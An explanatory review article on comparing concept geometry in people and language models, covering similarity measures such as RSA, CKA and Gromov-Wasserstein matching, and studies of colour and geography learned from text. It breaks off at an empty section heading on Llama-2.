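# Do text-trained and multimodal models converge on human-like concept geometry?

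## What is concept geometry, and how is it compared between people and models?

Concept geometry is the pattern of distances among a set of concepts, in people's judgments or inside a model. Most people judge red closer to orange than to green, and a hammer closer to a saw than to a lizard. With enough of these judgments about one set of items, researchers can map the items, much as they could map towns from a table of the distances between them. Psychologists have made such maps from human judgments since the 1950s. Language models and image models turn each word or picture into a list of numbers, and the distances between these lists give the model's concept geometry. Researchers can then measure how well the model's distances agree with people's.

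The comparison is most interesting for language models trained only on text. Such a model has processed a vast number of sentences about oranges but no pictures of them. If it still arranges colours as people do, written language must carry much of the structure of experience. The comparison also matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values, because a model might arrange concepts such as fairness and harm differently from the people who give it instructions.

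### From judgments to distances

The simplest way to study human concepts is to ask people to rate how similar things are. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) had ten people rate all 435 pairs among 30 items (15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians) from 1 (extremely dissimilar) to 7 (extremely similar). Such ratings fill a similarity matrix, a table of the similarity between every pair of items in a set. Multidimensional scaling, a technique that the psychologist Roger Shepard developed in the early 1960s, then places the items as points in a space with few dimensions. Pairs with high ratings land close together, so colours, for example, form a circle.

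Ratings have a weakness: one person's 5 is another person's 3. Many experimenters prefer the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three items and picks the one that fits least. Each choice marks the remaining two as the most similar pair. The largest collection of this kind, called THINGS, holds 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects, according to *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024). To turn choices into a geometry, researchers give each object a vector of coordinates *w* and suppose that people keep objects *i* and *j* together, and reject *k*, with probability

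$$p = \frac{e^{w_i\cdot w_j}}{e^{w_i\cdot w_j}+e^{w_i\cdot w_k}+e^{w_j\cdot w_k}}$$

They then adjust the coordinates until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Martin Hebart's group did this in 2020 with 1.46 million choices and a penalty that pushes most coordinates to zero. The result had 49 dimensions, which people could interpret.

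The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity is not a kind of distance, because distance is the same in both directions and similarity is not. His participants judged North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the objection also applies to AI systems, since they store everything as vectors in a space. A concept map is therefore an approximation for both people and models, and a symmetric matrix discards the asymmetries.

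The approximation holds up fairly well across methods. Suresh's group compared its ratings with two other sources on the same 30 items: American participants' choices of which of two words was closer to a target, and lists of features that Dutch-speaking Belgians had produced years before. Distances from the feature lists accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in distances from the choices and 84 per cent of the variation in distances from the ratings. Distances from the choices and ratings shared 72 per cent of their variation. But half the items were tools and half were reptiles or amphibians, and the maps from choices and from ratings showed little structure within either group, so a good part of the agreement may reflect only the distinction between tools and animals.

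### Two ways to obtain a model's geometry

A researcher can ask a language model the same questions in the same words and treat its answers as a participant's, or read the model's representations. A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes internally for a word, sentence or image. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes the usual picture, in which the vectors for "cat" and "kitten" point in similar directions and those for "cat" and "truck" do not. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. To get an odd-one-out choice, the researcher computes the cosine for each of the three pairs, finds the most similar pair and counts the remaining item as the model's choice.

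The two methods can disagree, even within one model. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 common English nouns. In a forced-choice task, the model saw a noun with 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related, and the trials covered every pair of nouns. In a free-association task, it produced five associated words for a noun. The study ran more than 17.5 million trials. Geometry from the forced choices correlated with geometry from the model's own representations at 0.43 on average, and geometry from free association at only 0.18. The pooled representations of the other seven models predicted a model's internal geometry better than its own answers did, with a correlation of 0.74.

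Some of that gap is surely noise. An average over every layer of seven models is a less noisy benchmark than a count of word choices, and free association produced so many different words that two nouns seldom shared replies. Any geometry read from a model's layers also depends on the layer and context the researchers choose. Agreement with the forced choices peaked about 30 per cent of the way through the network when the noun appeared in a short prompt, but about 72 per cent of the way through when the researchers averaged over 50 ordinary sentences containing it.

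A model's answers also depend on how the question is asked. When Suresh and colleagues had GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, list and verify features, the resulting distances captured 89 per cent of the variation in the human feature-list distances. Its direct ratings captured only 51 per cent of the variation in human ratings, and less than half of the variation in GPT-3's other two maps. Human maps from different tasks agreed with each other far better. The study used 30 items and models from the early 2020s, but newer models can be checked against themselves in the same way. Developers also further train chat models to avoid certain statements, so the answer to a direct question may reflect that training rather than the associations the model has learned. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, from 2023, gave cautious answers when asked outright about women and management, yet in a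 word-association test it often linked "Julia" with home and wedding and "Ben" with office and salary.

The effect of model size can also depend on how models are compared with people. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), a study of similarity judgments among words, found that agreement between models' choices and people's choices depended on model size, but agreement between models' representations and people's judgments did not.

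### Four colours by hand

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two similarity matrices over the same items to measure how similar their patterns are. Neuroscientists developed it to compare things with no units in common, such as recordings from a monkey's neurons and a human brain scan. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends correlating ranks instead of raw values, because there is seldom reason to expect a linear relation between two systems' similarities.

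Take red, orange, yellow and blue, with invented similarities between 0 and 1. Suppose people give this matrix:

| People | Red | Orange | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Orange | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Yellow | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |

And suppose a model gives this one:

| Model | Red | Orange | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
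| Red | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Orange | 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Yellow | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |

The diagonal is trivial and the lower half repeats the upper, which leaves six pairs to rank from most to least similar.

| Pair | Rank for people | Rank for model | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Orange–yellow | 2 | 2 | 0 |
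| Red–yellow | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Red–blue | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Orange–blue | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Yellow–blue | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. Spearman's rank correlation for *n* pairs is 1 − 6*S*/[*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *S* is that sum. For these six pairs, it is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. Many papers would call that strong agreement, but the model puts yellow between red and orange, whereas people put orange in the middle. Over the three pairs of warm colours, the correlation is −1, the lowest possible value.

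Spearman correlation can also score a crude model above a better one. A crude model might only separate warm colours from blue, giving all three warm pairs a similarity of 0.8 and all three pairs with blue 0.2. Its Spearman correlation with people is 0.88, even though it doesn't order the pairs within either group. A better model might order the pairs as people do, except that it moves red–blue from fourth place to last. Its correlation is 0.83. Kendall's tau-a, another rank correlation, scores the better model higher. It uses all 15 comparisons between two of the six pairs. It counts those where people and the model agree about which pair is more similar, subtracts those where they disagree, and divides by 15. Ties count as zero. The crude model scores 0.60 and the better one 0.73.

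Nili and colleagues found the same fault in a simulation with 92 images, where they knew the true geometry because they had built it. Under Spearman's correlation two models made of nothing but categories beat the true one, and under tau-a the true one won. GPT-3's word choices in the study of tools and reptiles look like a real case: they captured 80 per cent of the variation in human distances, while the arrangement inside each group looked very different from the human one. (Four colours, incidentally, are too few for any statistics. There are only 24 ways to shuffle four labels, and the toolbox requires at least 20 items for its shuffling test.)

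### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score of overall agreement between two similarity matrices, 1 when they are proportional. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into common use for comparing networks. The computation starts from two matrices, *K* and *L*, whose entries are products between the vectors of each pair of items. Centring subtracts the row and column averages. One then multiplies the centred matrices entry by entry, adds everything up, and divides by the sizes of both:

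$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the resulting score as the cosine of the angle between the centred matrices. Rotating a whole space or scaling it evenly does not change the score, which is sensible because two training runs from different random starts need not share axes. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Kornblith and colleagues intended this, and proved that a score that no invertible linear transformation can change is useless for wide networks, because once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, all full-rank representations get the same score.

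For the two colour matrices above, CKA is 0.95, even though the warm colours are reversed. Two thirds of the numerator comes from the diagonal, where each colour is compared with itself. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe a corrected estimator that removes the diagonal before centring, and on the same matrices it gives exactly 0. Neither number is reliable with only four items, but the example shows why the term "CKA" alone is not enough to identify what a researcher computed. Where local detail matters, some studies use the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the average share of an item's *k* closest neighbours that two models have in common.

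### How high a score could be

People disagree with each other, so no model can match them all. The human reliability ceiling is how well one group of people predicts another, and it is the highest score a model can be expected to reach. For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on this ceiling. The upper bound is the highest average correlation that any single matrix can have with the participants' matrices. For the lower bound, they leave out one participant, correlate that person's matrix with the average of the others, and repeat for everyone. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the ceiling is below 1 because even the true group matrix would not perfectly predict every individual.

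*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the ceiling for odd-one-out choices on THINGS at only 67.67 per cent. Guessing gives 33.3 per cent, so a model that matches 60 per cent of choices has covered more than three quarters of the distance between chance and the ceiling.

A ceiling also depends on which people took part. Sucholutsky and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,010 meanings across 41 languages, in which words for numbers and kin aligned well between languages, but words for natural kinds and common actions aligned much less well. In most of this research, "human-like" means similar to the volunteers who took part, often English speakers recruited online.

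### Probes and steering

Similarity matrices describe a whole arrangement at once. To look for a single property, such as latitude, researchers train a linear probe, a linear function that predicts the property from a model's representations. They collect the vectors for some thousands of place names, find the weighted sum of the vector's entries that best reproduces the known latitudes, and test that formula on places they held back. This test is essential because a formula with thousands of weights can fit a short list of places by chance.

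A successful probe shows that a model's internal state contains information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Ku and colleagues compare this to neuroscience, where researchers who find a correlation between a cell's firing and a behaviour need to switch the cell on or off to test whether it is causal. In language models, researchers often run the equivalent experiment with a steering vector, a direction they add to the model's internal state to push its output towards a concept. One common method is to average the representations of texts that express the concept, subtract the average for texts that do not, and add a multiple of the difference while the model generates its answer. If adding a vector for honesty makes the answer more honest, for example, that direction has a causal effect. It is harder to establish whether the model relies on the direction without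 steering.

### Can meaning come from text alone?

These measurements bear on an older argument about how symbols get their meaning, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters would lead to more characters, never to the things they refer to. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to the world through the senses, and that others can then get their meaning from those.

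The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller revived the point for language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything the messages are about. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning, which they define as the link between words and what a speaker intends by them. Current language models, trained on far more text than two islanders could exchange, can easily answer the islander's question.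 This undercuts the story as a prediction of what such systems can do, but the claim about meaning does not depend on that prediction.

The main reply is that people wrote the text while living among the things it describes, such as bears and sticks. Linguists have held since the 1950s that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, so relations among words should mirror relations among things. Ramidi and Scharp add that a single vector carries no meaning by itself. If the same algorithm is trained twice on the same data, the vector for "cat" will point in two different directions, but its relations to all the other words will stay the same.

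If the similarities among words match the similarities among the things they name, they could help pair words with things. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation of early word learning in which an agent already knew which images went with a small set of words. Shown two new words and two new images, it chose the pairing that best preserved their similarities to the concepts it knew. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90 per cent with 83. The human colour matrix above would allow something similar with no known pairs, because each colour has its own profile of similarities. Blue, for example, is far from every other colour. Attempts to match colours between people and models without labels depend on this unevenness, because a perfectly even colour wheel could be rotated without changing any distances, so several pairings would fit equally well.

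A defender of grounding can answer that the agent already had some pairs to start with, which is what Harnad asked for. The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. How much of the structure of experience survives in text is an empirical question, and researchers can use similarity matrices to measure it. Whether a system with the right structure means anything by "red" depends on what one takes meaning to be, so correlations can't settle it.

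### Agreement with whom, and about what?

Studies of concept geometry often conflate three claims: that models agree with each other, that they agree with people, and that they use a concept as people do. Evidence for each claim is weak evidence for the next one.

The correlation of 0.74 in Schiekiera and colleagues' study measures agreement among models and involves no human judgments. Models with similar designs, trained on similar web pages, could share an arrangement of concepts that no person has. Ramidi and Scharp raise a related doubt about agreement that does include people. All the data, whether text, pictures or brain scans, come from humans on Earth, so a common structure may reflect that shared origin rather than meaning itself.

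More capable models do not necessarily agree more with people. Sucholutsky and colleagues review research in which image models that recognised objects better often matched human similarity judgments worse.

How a concept is used is the hardest of these to infer from a map. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30 and 17 per cent of the time when there were 29, which Ku and colleagues attribute to "30" appearing much more often in ordinary text. A similarity matrix could place 29 and 30 side by side, as people do, without showing this difference. Sucholutsky and colleagues state that matching representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for matching behaviour. They still think the link is worth pursuing, because what a system learns to do shapes its representations, and its initial representations limit what it will learn to do.

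## Do models trained only on text recover the structure of colour?

Colour is a convenient first test because scientists have already measured how people perceive it. CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination published in 1976, gives every colour three coordinates: lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. Its designers chose the scales so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to a person with normal colour vision. Researchers can compare a language model's colour geometry with CIELAB without recruiting participants, but CIELAB is a formula and only approximates what people report.

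### Eighteen colour words and 330 chips

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether language models arrange colour words the way colours are arranged in the CIELAB colour space. They used 330 colour chips from the Munsell chart, a standard set of colour samples, and the 51 labels that speakers of American English had given each chip. They kept the 18 colour terms that passed a cutoff of 100 uses, which included "maroon" and "turquoise" but not "seafoam" or "puke". They recorded the representation of each term at every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models released between 2018 and 2020.

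Their first method, RSA, compared a model's matrix of similarities between colour terms with a human one. In the model's matrix, the similarity of two terms was the correlation between their vectors. For the human matrix, they placed each term at the average CIELAB position of its chips and gave two terms at distance *d* a similarity of exp(−0.001*d*²). Similarity levels off as *d* grows because they assumed that, beyond a certain point, more distance doesn't make two colours look any more different. They then measured the agreement between the two matrices with Kendall's tau.

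The second method was a linear probe that predicted a colour's CIELAB coordinates from the model's vectors. Eighteen terms are too few to train a probe on, so Abdou's group gave each chip its own vector by averaging the vectors of the terms people had used for it, weighted by how often they used each term. They trained the probe on five sixths of the chips and tested it on the rest, rotating so that each sixth was tested once. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the chips and trained the probe again. The score is the share of variation the real probe explained minus the share the control explained.

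These are the scores with the sentence context controlled across terms:

| Source of the word vectors | RSA, best layer | RSA, average layer | Linear map, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 |
| Word counts (three versions) | 0.11 to 0.17 | – | 0.70 to 0.72 |

The last two rows are baselines. The word counts record only which words occur near each other, and fastText stores one fixed vector per word, whatever the sentence. The linear-map scores are all high and nearly the same. The best language model beats fastText by six points, and BERT beats fastText by four.

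There is a reason to expect such a small gap. Write *p* for the share of people's labels for chip *c* that were term *t*, *e* for the vector of a term, and *W* for the linear map. The chip's vector and its predicted coordinates are

$$x_c=\sum_t p_{ct}\,e_t \qquad\qquad W x_c=\sum_t p_{ct}\,(W e_t)$$

Because there are only 18 terms and each vector is hundreds of numbers long, *W* can normally map each term to any coordinates. The probe can therefore learn from the training chips where "red" and "turquoise" belong, then blend those positions according to how people named a new chip. Eighteen random vectors would probably do nearly as well, although the probe's penalty on large weights leaves some room for the real vectors to help. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between names and coordinates that a probe using random vectors would need. Results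 for four sizes of BERT fit this reading. From the smallest to the largest, the linear-map score rose only from 0.73 to 0.74, while the best RSA score doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

RSA is the better evidence, then, and it shows a real but weak resemblance. When Abdou's group shuffled the colour positions, the correlations lost their statistical significance. But fastText did as well as the best language models, and better than any of them did at an average layer, so much of what the study found was already in the statistics of neighbouring words. The agreement also came from broad clusters. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet was near purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, but the order within the clusters did not consistently match.

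In all three models, warm colours such as red, orange and yellow aligned more closely with CIELAB than blues and greens did. Earlier research had found that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones, perhaps because the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou's group suggested that text reflects this bias. They also found that colour terms that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", aligned less well, while terms that modify many different nouns aligned better. Frequent use in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no measurable difference. So the models seem to learn colour words more from their varied uses than from explicit statements of what colour things are.

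### Less ordinary names

In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) went beyond 18 single words, using 953,522 pairs of colours and English names from a website where users invent names for colours, such as "mustard taxi yellow". They scored each name for concreteness and subjectivity, and repeated the linear map with three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Alignment with colour space was low overall and fell as the names became more subjective. Including a colour word in the name helped very little, with the BERT probe scoring 0.40 on names with one and 0.38 on names without.

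The same models did well on a different task. Loyola and colleagues showed them several completed comparisons between colour names, such as "rotten meat red" is darker than "ripe red pepper", then asked them to fill in the missing comparative for a new pair. The models often ranked the right word first among 81 candidates, and subjectivity hardly affected their accuracy. Some of this success may come from guessing common comparatives such as "darker", which fit many pairs.

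The paper concludes that models may need grounding for abstract and subjective names. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because even people can infer little about a colour from such names. Nobody could work out the exact coordinates of "mysterious skyscape" from its name. A human reliability ceiling for the same names would show how much of the drop is due to the models.

### Pairing colours without labels

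RSA requires knowing which item in one matrix corresponds to which item in the other. Gromov-Wasserstein matching doesn't, and pairs the items using only the distances within each matrix. Suppose someone has two maps of the same country at the same scale, but only one has town names. They could slide and turn one map over the other until the towns line up, then read the missing names off the labelled map.

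Let *D* and *D*′ be the two tables of distances. The method looks for a table of weights Γ, where Γ*ᵢₖ* says how strongly item *i* in the first set corresponds to item *k* in the second, that minimises

$$\mathrm{GWD}=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Each item has the same total weight to distribute. Matching *i* to *k* and *j* to *l* carries a small penalty when *i* and *j* are about as far apart as *k* and *l*. The researcher uses the labels only at the end, to calculate the matching rate, which is the share of items the method has paired with themselves.

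The invented matrices for red, orange, yellow and blue in the previous section show what this method adds. When each colour is paired with itself, the squared differences over the six pairs of colours add up to 0.0825. The lowest sum of all 24 one-to-one pairings, 0.0425, comes from pairing people's orange with the model's yellow and people's yellow with the model's orange. This shows that the model has the wrong colour in the middle. Only red and blue are matched to themselves, so the matching rate is 50 per cent, although Spearman's correlation was 0.77 and CKA was 0.95.

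### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, applied this method to people and OpenAI's GPT models. On a scale from 0 to 7, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated how different two colours looked. Together their ratings covered every pair among 93 colours. GPT-3.5 and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 rated the same pairs five times, with each colour given as a six-character hex code. As controls, the researchers computed distances between the colours in CIELAB and in RGB, which describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light. An earlier study by Raja Marjieh's group had found correlations of up to 0.8 with people on 23 colours, but without such controls.

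The search for the best pairing can get stuck on a poor solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times from random starts and kept the solution with the lowest cost. They never used the labels to choose. Compared with people who have typical colour vision, the results were:

| | Spearman correlation | Colours matched, of 93 | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 | 4.3% |
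| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get one colour in 93 right on average. CIELAB ranks second by correlation but last by matching, so a correlation of about 0.7 guarantees little about individual colours.

The matching rate includes only exact matches, so pairing one shade of blue with the next counts as a complete failure. Most of GPT-3.5's errors paired similar colours. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation rose by 0.15 and the matching rate by almost 80 points, but the rise in the matching rate does not show an eightfold gain in knowledge about colour.

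The colour-blind group also shows that a low matching rate can occur between two groups of people. Only one colour matched between this group and GPT-4, although the correlation was 0.67. GPT-4 thus resembled people with typical vision far more closely than colour-blind people did. But the colour-blind participants had a different task. They reported what they saw, while GPT-4 was first told that people had described colours by their hex codes, and it could draw on what it had learned about how most people see colours.

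### Hex codes, pictures and colour science

GPT-4's result is poor evidence of how much text can teach about experience, though it is often taken that way, because the model was trained on both text and images. Kawakita and colleagues attribute its answers to text or to a combination of text and images. The text-only model in their study, GPT-3.5, matched 11 colours. The difference between the two models can't be attributed to images either, because GPT-4 was also larger and was trained on more data. When the researchers showed coloured patches to the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, it matched slightly fewer colours than GPT-4 did from hex codes.

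Hex codes are a bigger problem. The code #9B081A gives the amounts of red, green and blue in base 16, which are 155, 8 and 26 out of 255. A model that receives it therefore has the values a screen uses to produce the colour, which the word "maroon" doesn't provide. Many web pages also list hex codes with colour names, explain how to convert them to other colour spaces, and give formulas for perceived difference. GPT-4 could have used any of these. Its ratings also correlated better with RGB and CIELAB distances than GPT-3.5's did, as one would expect if part of its advantage came from reading the codes.

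The two controls rule out the simplest explanation, that GPT-4 just reported distances in RGB or CIELAB, because it would then have matched only about five colours. They don't rule out a more elaborate calculation from the same numbers. Gromov-Wasserstein matching compares the distances themselves, scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a nonlinear change to the distances can change the result even when the order of the pairs stays the same. Kawakita's group computed its CIELAB distances with CIEDE2000, a corrected formula for colour difference, but did not make them level off for very different colours. Human ratings do level off, because they stop at 7 however different two colours are, and Abdou's group transformed its CIELAB distances nonlinearly for a similar reason. With such a transformation, CIELAB might match people on far more than 4 colours.

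Colour categories could also help. In *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments* (2026), seven observers rated each of 2,000 pairs of colours, and statistical models predicted the ratings better when they had graded colour categories as well as numerical coordinates. GPT-4 could have worked similarly, by decoding the numbers, finding a name such as "dark red", and combining the two. That knowledge would still come from text, but from tables and formulas that people wrote down after measuring colour, whereas the question about experience concerns what can be learned from ordinary talk about things like blood and sunsets. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), a study of image models, shows one way to separate these two sources. It statistically removes the effect of geometric colour distance and measures how much agreement with human colour categories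 remains.

### Newer text-only models

Two studies from 2026 repeated the test on the internal representations of small open models. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. They put each hex code into a short phrase, took the model's representation at every layer, and compared the distances between these representations with human similarity judgments. The colours were fragmented in the early layers and formed a circle much like the human one in the early-middle layers, most clearly in Llama-3-8B. The circle then decayed towards the output. In Qwen-3-4B, agreement with the human judgments recovered briefly in the later layers before falling again.

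The circle appears inside models that process only text, which removes one objection to the GPT-4 result but not the objection about hex codes. Singh and Chopra also printed models' continuations of the phrases. For #9B081A, these included "dark red", "maroon" and "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue". The percentages match the hex code almost exactly, so at least some of these models can convert hex codes into amounts of red, green and blue. The circle in the middle layers may be partly a result of that conversion.

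The agreement is much weaker for colour words, which don't offer that shortcut. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Gemma 2 on colour descriptions that people had written in several languages. It used CKA to compare the models' similarities with CIELAB's. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the highest score at any layer was between 0.20 and 0.26, and scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the score peaked at layer 0, which contains the fixed word vectors before the model processes them. The best match with fastText in 2021 was also in fixed word vectors. The hex-code circle, by contrast, took several layers to form, presumably because the model first had to interpret the digits.

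Scores peaked at 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", and at 0.07 to 0.10 for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". The researchers interpret this as evidence that perceptual structure appears mainly when language names a standard category. Shared words are a simpler explanation that could account for much of the difference. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the words in a description, so "bright red" and "dark red" have similar vectors because they share a word, and they also name similar colours. This would raise the score even in a model that did not represent red as closer to orange than to green. Single-word names, as in the 2021 study, avoid this problem.

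A model can also have low CKA and still encode colour. Linear probes on the same models distinguished warm colours from cool ones with up to 96.7 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. But colour accounts for a small part of what makes two descriptions similar inside the model. The models' arrangements of colours matched each other across languages much better than they matched CIELAB, with a CKA of 0.60 to 0.71 between languages at layer 0. Colour words can therefore have an arrangement that is shared across languages but differs a good deal from the perceptual one.

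Most of the models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, Qwen-3-4B, is a small model from 2025. The leading models of 2026 accept images as well as text, so a text-only test at larger scale would need a model trained without images.

### What people born blind know about colour

People blind since infancy also learn about colour from language. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness*, asked 16 students who had been totally blind by the age of six months to rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. Sixteen students who had lost their sight later and 16 sighted students did the same. Multidimensional scaling of the rankings gave a colour circle for all three groups. The early-blind students' circle differed only in that gold and yellow were swapped, as were purple and violet.

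Individual students differed widely, which the group map does not show. A two-dimensional map accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted students' judgments and 44 per cent in those of the students blind from birth. The figure for individual blind students ranged from 8 to 83 per cent, and the highest for a sighted student was 87. Most of the blind students said they hadn't thought of the rainbow or a colour wheel while ranking. They had learned about colour from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress for sighted people.

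In an earlier experiment, reported in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (Shepard and Cooper, 1992), six blind participants separated warm colours from cool ones but showed almost no trace of a colour circle. Their results all fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision. Participants with red-green colour blindness produced the full circle when they ranked colour names, but when they ranked actual colours, the circle collapsed along the red-green dimension. Kawakita's colour-blind participants rated actual colours, so their low matching rate is little evidence of what they know about colour from language. They might well have matched more than 7 colours if they had rated names instead.

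Later research supports the more generous view of what language can teach. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study in which Judy Kim's group compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people and found that the blind participants had a rich understanding of colour. Simple methods can also extract this kind of information from text. Many people born blind associate red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do, and *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) found the same associations in word vectors. Language doesn't always convey colour associations at full strength, though. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people.

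People can learn the colour circle from language, sometimes very accurately. Blind people have advantages over a text-only model, because they talk with people who correct them and have other senses for properties such as heat. But their results make it hard to argue that sight is necessary to learn how colours are arranged. Marmor's blind participants knew how colour names relate to each other, but she thought that if they gained sight, they would not be able to say which thing was red. In principle, they could work this out without labels by matching the relations between the names to the relations between the colours they saw. However, this requires very precise relations, and a typical blind participant's rankings were probably too rough.

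Knowing how colours relate is also different from using colour to judge objects. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) cites an experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. Text-only models have a similar weakness. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, a language model's representations failed most often on odd-one-out choices that people had made by colour.

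## Do text-only models recover space and time, and how does text carry that structure?

Places and dates are a cleaner test than colours in one respect, because a name like "Memphis" doesn't encode the city's location the way a hex code encodes a colour's values. Their true arrangement is also known exactly, so most researchers compare models with maps and calendars rather than with people's judgments.

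### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether writers tend to mention nearby cities together. They used 50 of the largest cities in the United States and samples from three mid-1990s newspapers, each three to five million words long. Because two cities may never share a paragraph in samples of that size, they used latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of words and paragraphs into 300 numbers per word, with similar numbers for words from similar contexts. They then computed the cosine between each pair of cities and used multidimensional scaling to turn the results into a flat map.

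The maps were rough. One axis correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which could have produced the pattern, so Louwerse and Zwaan also counted how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion-word collection. These counts gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. In the newspaper maps, frequently mentioned cities were generally closer to their true positions than rarely mentioned ones.

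Twenty-eight students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet. Their average positions were much more accurate than the newspaper maps, with correlations above 0.8 with the true longitudes and latitudes. The newspaper maps accounted for 16 to 35 per cent of the variation in the students' positions, and Louwerse and Zwaan suggested that people may learn some geography from ordinary reading. But both kinds of map resemble the real one, so they would correlate with each other even if the students had learned everything from atlases.

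A map made this way has no fixed orientation, because multidimensional scaling finds two axes without identifying which end is north. A mirror image would fit the distances equally well. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) describes this as a general limit of the early text-based maps, which gave the layout of cities but not their absolute locations. Getting latitudes requires the true positions of at least a few places.

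### Latitude and date inside Llama-2

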